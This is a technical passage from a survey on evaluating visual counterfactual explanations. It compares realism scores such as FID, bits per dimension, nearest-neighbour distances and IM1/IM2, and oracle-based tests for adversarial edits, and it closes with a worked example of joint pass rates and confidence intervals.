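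*CounterFlow* warns that its FIDs are higher than usual because each one uses only the test images of a single class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 2,048 features. Some evaluations use far fewer. Qiao and colleagues' flip rates on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 queries per comparison. Their method's FID ranges from 72 to 135 on ImageNet, compared with 3.9 and 5.6 on the celebrity faces. The ImageNet task is harder, but the small sets probably account for some of the gap.

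### Bits per dimension

FID can't score a single example, because one image has no covariance. Vaeth and colleagues instead ask how many bits a file would need to store the example, if the compression scheme were built from the generator's distribution. Likely images get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes, and an image with probability p needs −log₂ p bits. Dividing by D, the number of values in the image, gives bits per dimension. The score is the difference between the example x′ and its query x:

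extra bits per dimension = [log₂ p(x) − log₂ p(x′)] / D

The score is positive when the example is less likely than the query and negative when it is more likely. Diffusion models don't provide p exactly, so Vaeth and colleagues use a standard lower bound on it.

They tested the score on two datasets. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the counterfactuals put glasses on faces without them. On SportBalls, a synthetic dataset that Vaeth and colleagues created, each picture has three balls on a white background, and the counterfactuals remove the soccer balls. For comparison, they made adversarial examples by following the classifier's gradient in the pixels. They also made two sets with part of their method switched off, either the term that keeps the example close to the query or the term that uses the classifier. The table gives the mean extra bits per dimension for each set,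 with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Set of examples | CelebA | SportBalls |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | −0.4 (0.2) | +0.3 (0.4) |
| Adversarial examples | +1.1 (0.4) | +0.4 (0.1) |
| Without closeness | +0.2 (0.4) | +0.6 (0.4) |
| Without classifier | −0.5 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.1) |

On CelebA the score separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples well. Their averages differ by 1.5 bits per dimension, several times either standard deviation. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 dimensions, so the average counterfactual needs about 4,900 fewer bits than its query and the average adversarial example about 13,500 more.

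On SportBalls the gap is only 0.1, well within the counterfactuals' standard deviation of 0.4, so no threshold on this score would reliably separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Images made without the closeness term average even higher than the adversarial examples, although the soccer balls in them are visibly replaced and the adversarial examples look just like the queries.

The evidence is also thin, since each average covers 16 examples from only four query images. The diffusion model that produced the counterfactuals was also used to score them, which gives them an advantage over adversarial examples made by changing pixels directly. Scoring with a separately trained model would make the comparison fairer.

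The score measures resemblance to all the data, not to the target class, so the images made without the classifier can score best even if they still belong to their original class. A model trained only on the target class could compute p(x′) instead, but the score would then no longer be a simple comparison with the query, which belongs to another class.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

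On CelebA, counterfactuals had a higher likelihood, on average, than the real photographs they came from. An edited photograph can hardly be more realistic than the original, so likelihood must depend on something besides realism.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) first reported how serious this problem can be. Models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) notes that the failure affects variational autoencoders, flow models and PixelCNN, which generates an image pixel by pixel. It also cites an older finding that high likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for generating good images.

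One explanation is that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. A house number is mostly plain background with a few strokes, while a photograph of a frog is full of texture. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as most likely when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

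This matters for explanations because generators often smooth out fine detail. A counterfactual face with fewer pores and stray hairs would need fewer bits than the photograph, so it would score as more realistic. Smoothing may partly explain the −0.4 on CelebA, but Vaeth and colleagues did not test for it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offer another explanation, that the most likely point of a distribution can be very unlike its samples. Take an image whose 12,288 values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest when every value is exactly 0, which is a blank image. But the squared values of a real draw add up to about 12,288, compared with 0 for the blank image. The log density of the blank image is higher than that of a typical draw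 by half a natural-log unit per dimension, or 0.72 bits. On Vaeth and colleagues' scale, the blank image would therefore score −0.72 against a typical query, which is better than their average CelebA counterfactual, even though the distribution practically never produces anything close to a blank image.

A minimum likelihood such as p(x′) ≥ ε can therefore reject noisy images but accept blank or over-smoothed ones. Nalisnick and colleagues instead test whether an input's likelihood is typical of real data, which rules out values that are too high as well as too low. Their test detected unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases, but not all. The 2019 paper on input complexity corrects the likelihood with an estimate of the image's complexity, such as its compressed file size, and reports detection at least as good as that of the best methods of the time.

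These experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and mostly used older generators, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in current diffusion or flow models. An evaluator can check by scoring three sets of images with the model: real images kept out of training, blurred copies of those images, and images from an unrelated dataset. If the model assigns higher likelihood to the blurred or unrelated images than to the real ones, a low bit count is not evidence that a counterfactual is realistic.

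### Distance to real examples

Measuring how far an example is from real ones avoids the need for a likelihood. Altmeyer and colleagues use the average distance to a sample of n training examples from the target class:

implausibility(x′) = (1/n) · Σ dist(x′, xᵢ)

This measure averages a counterfactual's distances to the target-class examples. It is adapted from an earlier measure that used only the nearest example, which might be an outlier. Suppose the target class has values of 3, 4 and 5 on some feature, plus a mislabelled example at 0. Counterfactuals at 0.1 and 4.1 are both 0.1 from their nearest neighbour, so they score the same on the earlier measure. Their average distances to all four examples are 2.95 and 1.55, so the one at 4.1 correctly scores as more typical.

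But averaging the distance over the whole class rewards examples that blend different styles. For instance, a target class might have three equally common styles at the corners of a triangle with sides 10 units long. An example on one corner has an average distance of (0 + 10 + 10)/3 ≈ 6.7. An example in the middle of the triangle, where there is no real data, gets a better score because its average distance is about 5.8.

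Zaher and colleagues instead average over the 16 training images nearest the example in the target class and the 16 nearest outside it. Their semantic margin is the average distance to the images outside the target class minus the average distance to those in it, so it is positive when the example is closer to the target class. They measure distance in the features of a robust network rather than in pixels, and they did not use this network to generate the counterfactuals.

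The average margin was 0.74 for PCG and −0.48 for REVISE, whose images remained closer to other classes despite their high flip rate. RSGD and RSGD-C averaged 0.03 and 0.05, so their images were about equally close to both groups.

The margin measures which class an example resembles more, not how much it resembles either. An image at a distance of 100 from the target class and 101 from the others has a margin of 1, and so does an image at distances of 1 and 2. The evaluator should therefore also report the example's distance to the target class, along with the same distance for real target-class images that were not used to train the classifier or the generator.

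The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of neighbours. Altmeyer and colleagues use ordinary Euclidean distance by default and recommend other distances for some kinds of data. In pixels, a handwritten 7 moved slightly to the left can be further from the original than a blurred 7 in the same place. (Altmeyer and colleagues also apply the average to samples drawn from the classifier itself, as a measure of faithfulness.)

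### IM1 and IM2

Van Looveren and Klaise proposed two scores based on autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds images like those it was trained on more accurately than other images, so its errors indicate whether an example resembles its training data. The scores use three autoencoders: AEₒ, trained on the original class; AEₜ, trained on the target class; and AE, trained on all the data.

- IM1(x′) = ‖x′ − AEₜ(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AEₒ(x′)‖² + ε)
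- IM2(x′) = ‖AEₜ(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values. Lower is better for both scores.

IM1 divides the target-class autoencoder's reconstruction error by the original-class autoencoder's, so errors of 2 and 8 give an IM1 of 0.25. Van Looveren and Klaise show a 5 that a search altered just enough for the classifier to label it a 3. It still looks like a 5, so an autoencoder trained on 5s should reconstruct it better than one trained on 3s, which would put IM1 above 1. IM2 is low when the target-class autoencoder and the general one produce nearly the same reconstruction, which is supposed to show that the example fits both the target class and the data as a whole.

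Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) tested both scores in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. They trained the autoencoders on MNIST digits, then scored real digits of the target class and random images from EMNIST, a related dataset. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups, but IM2 did not, so they left IM2 out of their evaluation.

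Hvilshøj and colleagues found that an almost completely black image got a better IM2 score than a legible 8. The black image contains almost nothing to reconstruct, so the two autoencoders produce similar reconstructions. Dimming an image can also improve its score when black pixels have the value 0. If dimming halves the pixel values and both reconstructions, the squared difference in the numerator falls to a quarter, but the denominator falls only to a half. IM2 therefore halves, even though the image is harder to read.

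A large denominator can also produce a good score without any improvement in the reconstructions, as Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) note in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*. The denominator also depends on how the evaluator stores the image. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and each black pixel adds nothing to the denominator on a scale from 0 to 1 but adds 0.5 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

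Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same counterfactuals on both scales, with new autoencoders for each:

| Method | IM2 × 100, pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 | IM2 × 100, pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 0.53 | 1.94 |
| Hvilshøj and colleagues | 0.17 | 1.47 |

Hvilshøj and colleagues' method is better on both scales. But a reader who took 0.53 from one paper and 1.47 from another would conclude the opposite. A reader could easily make this mistake, because Van Looveren and Klaise used the first scale and Mahajan, Tan and Sharma used the second.

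IM1 is more reliable but can still mislead about single examples. Hvilshøj and colleagues turned an image of a 1 into a 7 and, separately, into a 0. The two results looked equally realistic, but the 7 scored twice as well, perhaps because a 0 has more white pixels that the autoencoder can reconstruct incorrectly. They recommend using IM1 only to compare averages over many examples.

Even average IM1 scores failed on more complex images. On celebrity faces, the three methods that Hvilshøj and colleagues compared averaged 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03, and the method with the most realistic faces had the worst score. IM1 is also a ratio, so it hides the size of the errors. Errors of 200 and 800 give the same 0.25 as errors of 2 and 8. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show the difference.

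IM1 is still used, for example as one of the evaluation measures in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026). But few shared autoencoders exist for computing it, so scores from different papers usually depend on different networks.

### Choosing a measure

None of these scores has a fixed passing value. An FID of 60 could be excellent for 1,000 images and poor for 50,000, and a distance of 12 can't be interpreted without a unit. The evaluator can get a reference point by scoring real images of the target class as if they were counterfactuals. For FID, this means comparing two separate sets of real images, one the size of the counterfactual set and the other the size of the comparison set. For single examples, it means finding the range of scores that held-out real images receive.

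| Examples available | Purpose | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Decide whether to show it to a user | Average distance to the nearest target-class images, in the features of a separate network | Compare with the distances of held-out real images |
| One | Find noise or unnatural smoothness | Extra bits per dimension | Flag scores that are unusually low as well as unusually high |
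| Tens or hundreds | Compare methods | Averages of single-example scores, with their spread; IM1 for simple images such as digits | Use the same queries, autoencoders and pixel scale for every method |
| Several thousand per class | Compare the realism of generators | Target-class FID | Don't take the features from the explained classifier |
| Several thousand per class | Compare methods that may produce adversarial changes | Target-class FID with robust features | Use a robust network that had no part in generating the examples |
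| Several thousand, with no class labels | Check general realism | Split FID | Unchanged queries can still score well |

The sample sizes are approximate, and a network with fewer features needs fewer images. With several hundred images, an evaluator can still report FID beside the averages if they also give the score for real images for comparison. The table omits IM2 because a nearly black image can score better on it than a legible digit.

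## Detecting adversarial changes that pass both checks

An explanation can produce the intended classifier decision, score well on realism and still be an adversarial example. A change to an image can be too small to affect a realism score but large enough to change the classifier's decision.

A simplified classifier shows how this happens. It multiplies each of the 12,288 values in a 64 × 64 colour image by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. Someone adds 0.01 to each value with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each of the others. The total rises by 12,288 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 6.1, enough to move the probability from 5% to 95%, although each value has changed by only 1% of its range.

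Suppose a feature in another network is also a weighted sum of these values, with weights of the same size but unrelated signs. The increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the feature typically changes by only about √12,288 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06. FID compares the means and covariances of features like this one, so it hardly changes either.

Because of the same cancellation, running the example through a second classifier can help detect an adversarial change. A real smile should change both classifiers' answers, but a pattern fitted to one classifier's weights should not change the other's answer. The test gets weaker as the classifiers become more alike. If their weights have the same sign for 60% of the values, the pattern still raises the second classifier's total by about 1.2.

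### Good scores for tiny changes

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the common measures on three explanation methods. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's search follows the classifier's gradient in the pixels and makes small, scattered changes. Van Looveren and Klaise's method also pulls the image towards a typical example of the target class, but its images looked about as unrealistic. The third method, their own, uses an invertible network that both classifies and generates images. It changes the network's internal code for the image until the class changes, then runs the network backwards to get a picture. These changes are larger and look more realistic.

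Their more complex test added or removed makeup on celebrity faces. In the table, the size of the change is the sum of the absolute pixel differences plus the Euclidean distance. Every column except the target-class rate covers only the examples that flipped the decision.

| Method | Target-class rate | Size of change | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 96.1% | 147 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
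| Van Looveren and Klaise | 81.1% | 344 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
| Invertible network | 99.3% | 684 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

The pixel search scores best on size of change and IM2, as it did on IM1, but its faces look less realistic than the invertible network's. Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest that tiny changes add almost nothing to an autoencoder's error, even if the autoencoder fails to reproduce them.

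The invertible network had the best FID on faces, but on handwritten digits the pixel search scored better (50.2 against 90.7), even though people would find the target digit harder to recognise in its images than in the invertible network's. These FIDs use 256 features from a network of the same design as the classifier that the pixel search explains, so standard FID might give different results.

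The invertible network explains its own decisions, while the other two methods explain an ordinary image classifier, so the table can't show which method is best. Hvilshøj and colleagues intended it only to test the measures.

### The oracle score and the Label Variation Score

The last column of the table is a remedy that Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed. They trained a second classifier o, which they call the oracle, with the same design as the ordinary classifier but different initial weights. The **oracle score** is the share of counterfactuals on which it agrees with the explained classifier f:

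Oracle score = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x′ₙ) = o(x′ₙ)]

The oracle score ranks the invertible network first on both faces and digits. But the pixel search's 82.8% on faces is high for a method that makes adversarial-like changes. If the oracle did not respond to these changes, it would keep its original answer on most faces and the score would be low, as it is for Van Looveren and Klaise's method. Most of the pixel search's changes therefore affected the oracle too. The changes may contain traces of real makeup, or the classifier and the oracle may share a weakness, and the score can't distinguish between these possibilities.

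The result also depends on the oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues evaluated the same digit counterfactuals with two oracles, trained on differently scaled pixels. The pixel search scored 73.4% with one oracle and 48.3% with the other, while the invertible network scored 93.1% and 91.9%. An evaluator should therefore train several oracles and report the spread of scores.

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) object that the formula counts agreement on any class, even if it isn't the requested one. If an evaluator includes failed attempts, a method that returns every query unchanged can score almost 100%, because two accurate classifiers agree on most real images. Hvilshøj and colleagues avoided this by scoring only successful flips. Väth and colleagues instead recommend the oracle target accuracy, the share of examples that the second classifier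 assigns to the requested class.

Where the data have several labels per image, Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend the **Label Variation Score**. It uses a separate classifier oₗ for each label l and measures how much that classifier's output changes between the query and the counterfactual:

LVSₗ = (1/N) · Σ JS[oₗ(xₙ), oₗ(x′ₙ)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and at most 1 when measured in bits. If the makeup classifier's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.53. If the smile classifier's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.014. A good makeup counterfactual should have a high score for makeup, probably a fairly high one for lipstick, and a low one for smiling.

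The invertible network's faces followed this pattern, affecting the labels for makeup, lipstick and attractiveness more than those for smiling and high cheekbones. Van Looveren and Klaise's method had less effect on all five labels, which suggests its changes mainly affected the classifier it was explaining.

The score doesn't distinguish the direction of a change, so removing makeup counts as much as adding it. It also can't detect a change in anything without a label, such as the lighting.

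### Adversarial changes among realistic images

Keeping the search on the data manifold removes much of the pixel-level tampering, but it does not remove the classifier's erratic responses across realistic images, which Bender and colleagues (2025) point out.

Suppose a row of realistic faces runs from serious at position 0 to a broad smile at position 1. The classifier labels every face from 0.5 upwards as smiling, along with those in a narrow band around 0.2. A search for the smallest realistic change that makes the classifier label the face at 0 as smiling stops in that band, at a face that few people would call smiling. Even a perfect measure of realism could not flag the result, because every face in the row is realistic.

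To detect such cases, Bender and colleagues distil the explained classifier, which means training another network to reproduce its outputs. The copy starts from different random weights. It should learn the broad pattern, that faces above 0.5 are smiling, but it is less likely to have the same narrow band at 0.2. The **non-adversarial rate** is the share of successful flips that also cross the copy's decision boundary:

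Non-adversarial rate = (examples that flip both networks) / (examples that flip the explained classifier)

The denominator leaves out failed attempts, but multiplying by the flip rate gives the share of all attempts that flip both networks. Bender and colleagues compared four methods on classifiers for two attributes of celebrity faces, and the last column of this table adds the product:

| Task | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flips both, share of all attempts |
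|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Smiling | DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Smiling | FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling | SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| Blond hair | ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 41.0% |
| Blond hair | DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 59.0% |
| Blond hair | FastDiME | 75.0% | 52.3% | 39.2% |
| Blond hair | SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 89.0% |

FastDiME is a faster relative of DiME, and SCE, the smooth counterfactual explorer, is Bender and colleagues' own method.

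On blond hair, DiME and SCE have almost the same flip rate, but 89% of SCE's attempts flip both networks, compared with 59% of DiME's. On smiling, ACE is best at 97% and SCE is last at 75%. ACE does much worse on hair, possibly because it penalises widespread pixel changes and hair covers far more of the picture than a mouth does. An evaluator should therefore test a method on the task it will be used for.

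Nearly all of these percentages are consistent with whole-number counts from 100 attempts. For example, DiME's 64.1% would be 59 of its 92 flips. With samples of that size, the difference between 78% and 75% on smiling could easily be chance, but the gap between 89% and 59% on blond hair is too large for that.

The test may favour SCE. SCE distils the explained classifier into a copy with a smoother output, follows that copy's gradient, and stops when the explained classifier's own decision flips. The smoothing is meant to remove features like the narrow band at 0.2. But the test uses another distilled copy to evaluate the result, so part of SCE's high rate may come from what distilled copies have in common.

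A meaningful change that stops just past the decision boundary can also lower the non-adversarial rate. If the classifier gives a changed face a probability of 0.51 for blond, a copy with a slightly different boundary may give it 0.49. The evaluator can check for this by measuring how often the two agree on real images that the classifier scores near 0.51. If they often disagree on those images, a low non-adversarial rate is weak evidence that the changes are adversarial.

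### On the manifold, stable nearby and aligned with the boundary

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues set out three conditions for a counterfactual x′ of a query x to be faithful, in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*:

- On the manifold: x′ is a realistic image.
- Stable nearby: the classifier also gives the new class to all realistic images within a small distance ϱ of x′.
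- Aligned with the decision boundary: |cos(x − x′, w)| ≈ 1, where w is the main direction perpendicular to the boundary near x.

The face at 0.2 is on the manifold but not stable, because a slightly bigger or smaller smile returns it to the original class. Alignment excludes changes to minor features. For example, if a classifier predicts blondness mostly from hair colour and slightly from the presence of a beard, the explanation should change the hair.

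Nobody can check these conditions exactly on real photographs, so the 2026 paper uses proxies. The non-adversarial rate is the proxy for stability. For alignment, Bender and colleagues use a score called unbiasedness, which requires two known features that compete, such as hair colour and sex. The dominant feature is the one that better predicts the classifier's answer on images where the two point to different classes. The score is

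unbiasedness = exp(−|ln r|), with r = q/ν

where ν is how often the dominant feature matches the classifier's answer on those conflicting images, and q is the share of counterfactuals that change the dominant feature at least as much as the other. The score equals r or 1/r, whichever is smaller. Suppose the classifier follows hair colour in 80% of conflicts. If hair changes at least as much as sex in 60% of the counterfactuals, r is 0.75 and so is the score. If it does so in all of them, r is 1.25 and the score is 0.8, because the explanations then understate the influence of sex.

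The paper has no numerical proxy for being on the manifold. Bender and colleagues left out FID because it scores a whole set of images, and printed every attempt for 16 randomly chosen faces instead. The printed faces showed that SCE often flipped the decision of a deliberately biased hair classifier by painting masks and textures that don't belong on a face, even though its non-adversarial rate on that classifier was 96.5%. These changes also fooled the distilled copy. A universal adversarial pattern, one that fools every classifier trained on the same data, would pass too. Bender and colleagues therefore call their scores necessary but not sufficient.

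The stability condition concerns how the explained classifier labels many nearby images, but its proxy, the non-adversarial rate, uses a different network's label for one image. An evaluator with a good generator can test stability more directly by producing slight, realistic variations of the example and running them through the explained classifier. In the row of faces, variations of the face at 0.2 would mostly fall outside the narrow band and lose the new label. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* runs a similar test on graphs.

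### Real quirks and shared weaknesses

Suppose a hospital puts a small metal marker on the X-rays of its sickest patients, and a classifier learns to treat the marker as a sign of disease. A counterfactual that adds the marker to a healthy X-ray changes the classifier's label to diseased. A second classifier trained on other hospitals' X-rays still labels the image healthy, so the oracle score counts against the explanation, even though the explanation correctly shows that the first classifier relies on the marker.

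Whether this counterfactual is adversarial depends on the definition. Väth and colleagues call an example adversarial if the classifier gets its class wrong, which makes the marked X-ray adversarial. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) follows an older definition, "imperceptible non-random perturbation", which excludes the marked X-ray because the marker is visible. The older definition is more useful for explanations because users can learn something from a visible change that fools the classifier.

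Väth and colleagues found that such disagreements can be common. They generated counterfactuals for classifiers trained on ImageNet, for example by changing images of cheetahs into leopards. Four classifiers assigned 90% to 99% of their own counterfactuals to the requested class. When other trained classifiers judged the same images, they usually agreed on fewer than half, with rates from 28% to 64%. A fifth classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes, accepted 84% of its own counterfactuals, and the judges accepted 66% to 76% of them.

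Väth and colleagues concluded that most of the classifiers rely on features that don't define the class, and that users should trust those classifiers less. They did not count the low rates against the explanation method. That reading is plausible, but the rates could be low whether the features are visible cues or invisible noise. The judges also misclassify real photographs. Two have ImageNet accuracies of only 58% and 63%, so they might reject many genuine leopards too. A fairer comparison would include each judge's acceptance rate for real images of the requested class.

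*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses disagreement between the explained classifier and an oracle, which is a classifier trained on data without the misleading cue. The method discards a counterfactual if the two classifiers agree about it, and otherwise adds it to the training data to correct the explained classifier. It would keep the marked X-ray, although the same image would lower an oracle score.

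A second classifier can also accept a change that has nothing to do with the classifier being explained. Väth and colleagues ran their method on an untrained network with random weights. The network never assigned an image to the requested class, but the judges assigned 14% to 23% of the images to it. The method steers its changes partly with the gradients of the adversarially robust classifier, which was also the source of the leopard features. Without those gradients, the judges' acceptance rates for the four ordinary classifiers fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, so some of the earlier agreement depended on the robust classifier. An evaluator should count an example only if the explained classifier also assigns it to the requested class, and even then the robust classifier may have determined which features changed.

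### An independent classifier or a distilled copy

A distilled copy seems better suited to the marked X-ray, because it is trained on the explained classifier's outputs and could learn the same reliance on the marker. But it could also inherit the classifier's adversarial weaknesses, and the test would then miss changes that exploit them.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that distilled copies of a network sometimes inherit its weakness to adversarial images. They made adversarial images against one network and tried the successful ones on other networks. The images fooled an independently trained network 44.2% of the time and distilled copies 48% to 52% of the time. Copies were no easier to fool with images made against an unrelated network, so they had inherited part of the original's particular weakness. When the original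 was a vision transformer and the copy a convolutional network, a very different design, the copies were no easier to fool than the independent network. Neither kind of second classifier is a strict filter, since even the independent network would have accepted more than two fifths of these adversarial images.

The copies also inherited ordinary behaviour. Ojha and colleagues trained a network to ignore changes in colour, and its answer stayed the same on 92.5% of recoloured images. The figure was 71.3% for an independent network and 82.1% for a copy trained without recoloured images. In another experiment, a copy was trained on data chosen to produce fair results, but it still treated racial groups less equally after learning from a biased original.

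Later work found that copies can be much less faithful than this. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared copies with control networks that never learned from the original. On a set of small photographs, the controls disagreed with the original on 15.3% of test images and the copies on 15.1%, so learning from the original made almost no difference to agreement. When the original had trained on heavily altered photographs, the controls disagreed on 19.6% and the copies on 13.6%, and the copies' agreement with the original rose much more on its mistakes than on its correct answers.

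This bias towards mistakes is partly useful for checking explanations, because mistakes often reveal odd cues. But an evaluator can't assume that a copy behaves like the original. Before using a copy, they should measure how often it and an independent network each agree with the explained classifier on held-out real images, and look separately at the images the explained classifier gets wrong. If the copy agrees no more often than the independent network does, it serves only as another independent network.

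The training data matter as well. An independent network trained on the same hospital's X-rays would probably learn to use the marker too. To find out whether a flip depends on the marker, the independent network needs data in which the marker is unrelated to disease. With a copy that has passed the comparison and an independent network trained on such data, an evaluator can interpret a successful flip as follows:

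| Distilled copy | Independent network | Likely interpretation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Flips | A meaningful change, or a weakness that all three networks share | Look at the image for masks, textures or no visible change |
| Flips | Does not flip | A cue that the explained classifier learned from its data | Keep the example and identify the cue |
| Does not flip | Flips | An example close to the boundary, or an inaccurate copy | Check the explained classifier's probability |
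| Does not flip | Does not flip | A response specific to the explained classifier's weights | Test slight variations on the explained classifier |

In the last row, the explained classifier still gives the wrong answer on that image, which matters if a hospital is using the classifier. But if slight variations of the image restore the original answer, the error is isolated and is weak evidence of how the classifier usually decides.

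## Reaching a joint verdict on both requirements

Checking agreement and data consistency separately gives an evaluator two averages, which do not determine how many examples pass both checks. Suppose 80% of examples agree with the classifier and 80% are realistic. If the same examples fail both checks, 80% pass both. If different examples fail each check, 40% fail one or the other and only 60% pass both. In general, if a share a of examples agree and a share r are realistic, the share that do both lies between

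max(0, a + r − 1) and min(a, r)

If 60% of explanations pass each check, between 20% and 60% pass both. Multiplying the two shares gives the correct figure only if passing one check doesn't affect the chance of passing the other. That is doubtful here, since a query far from the decision boundary may need a large edit, and large edits are more likely to look unrealistic.

These bounds limit the share of counterfactuals that can pass both checks in some published results. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) tests realism with rules that forbid combinations of values, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience. Depending on the dataset, 55.9% to 100% of the counterfactuals from DiCE, a widely used generator, broke at least one rule. Even if all of them changed the classifier's decision, at most 44.1% could pass both checks on the best dataset, and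 none on the worst. In *CounterFlow*, the diffusion method FastDiME reached the requested class on 16% of CIFAR-10 images, so its joint share can't exceed 16%, however realistic the images look.

To find the **joint pass rate**, the evaluator has to score each example on both checks, then divide the number that pass both by the number of attempts. This rate also equals the flip rate multiplied by the share of successful flips that are realistic. If 90% of attempts flip the decision and 70% of those flips are realistic, the joint pass rate is 63%. FID can't provide the share of realistic flips because it isn't defined for a single example.

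### Setting the realism threshold

Deciding whether an explanation is realistic enough to pass requires a threshold, but the formal definitions don't specify its value. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) lets the user choose the minimum density, depending on how plausible the explanations should be.

Held-out real examples of the target class give the number a meaning. Suppose the realism score is an image's average distance to its 16 nearest target-class images, measured in the features of a separate network. The evaluator can then set the threshold as follows:

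1. Set aside 199 real target-class images that no model in the evaluation has trained on and that are not among the images used to measure distance.
2. Resize and save them in the same way as the generated examples, so that the score does not respond to file compression.
3. Compute the distance for each one and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the 190th distance as the threshold, and pass any generated example at or below it.

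A new real image's distance is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 positions before, between or after the 199 sorted distances, so the image passes with probability 190/200, or 95%. Some scores, such as bits per dimension, can be suspiciously good as well as bad, so they need two limits. Accepting scores between the 5th and 195th sorted values also passes 95% of new real images.

The evaluator should fix the threshold before scoring any counterfactuals. The 95% figure is still a choice, and repeating the calculation at 90% and 99% shows whether the verdict depends on it.

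A strict threshold can also hide differences between classifiers. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) proves that counterfactuals required to meet a minimum density do not depend on the classifier if the classifier is perfect. If two classifiers label every sufficiently dense point correctly, the nearest dense point in the other class is the same for both, even if they rely on different features. An evaluator could find that point from the data alone. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them exactly, but it is a reason not to treat a high joint pass rate as proof of faithfulness.

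### A worked example with 100 attempts

Suppose an evaluator tests a generator on 100 X-rays that the classifier correctly labels diseased, and requests a healthy version of each. The evaluator decides in advance that at least 75% of attempts must pass both checks. These are the invented results:

| | Realistic | Not realistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "healthy" | 62 | 18 | 80 |
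| Classifier answers "diseased" | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Each check alone has an 80% pass rate, which is above the required 75%. The joint pass rate is only 62%.

With 100 attempts, some of the shortfall could be chance. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion p from n attempts, is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.62 and n = 100, it runs from 52% to 71%. The whole interval is below 75%, so the generator fails. If the interval had included 75%, the result would have been undecided, and the evaluator would have needed more attempts. With 400 attempts, the margin shrinks to about 5 percentage points either way.

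The requirement should also allow for the threshold's errors. The threshold rejects 5% of real images, so even a perfect generator would score about 95%.

The individual cells can help the evaluator decide what to fix. The 18 realistic images that are still "diseased" may need stronger edits, but stronger edits could make the 18 unrealistic ones worse. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any example that the explained classifier does not assign to the requested class. If the evaluator also discards unrealistic examples, users see only the 62 that pass both checks. The rate should still count the other 38 attempts, because those patients get no explanation.

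The interval treats the attempts as independent. Väth and colleagues made 3,300 examples for each classifier by altering each of 300 photographs towards 11 target classes. A photograph that is hard to alter may fail for several target classes, so the interval would be too narrow. Resampling whole photographs, each with all 11 of its examples, avoids this.

Comparisons between generators should use the same queries. Suppose a second generator passes on 70 of the 100 X-rays, including 20 on which the first fails, while the first passes on 12 on which the second fails. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about 22% of the time. The second generator's lead of 8 points is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

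### Trade-off curves

Most generators have a setting that controls how strongly they edit, and a joint pass rate measures a generator at only one value of that setting. *Counterfactual Training* notes that a gradient search reaches the target class more often with more or larger steps. A comparison at a single setting may therefore reflect how strongly each method was allowed to edit. A trade-off curve avoids this by running each method at several strengths and plotting its scores on the two requirements against each other.

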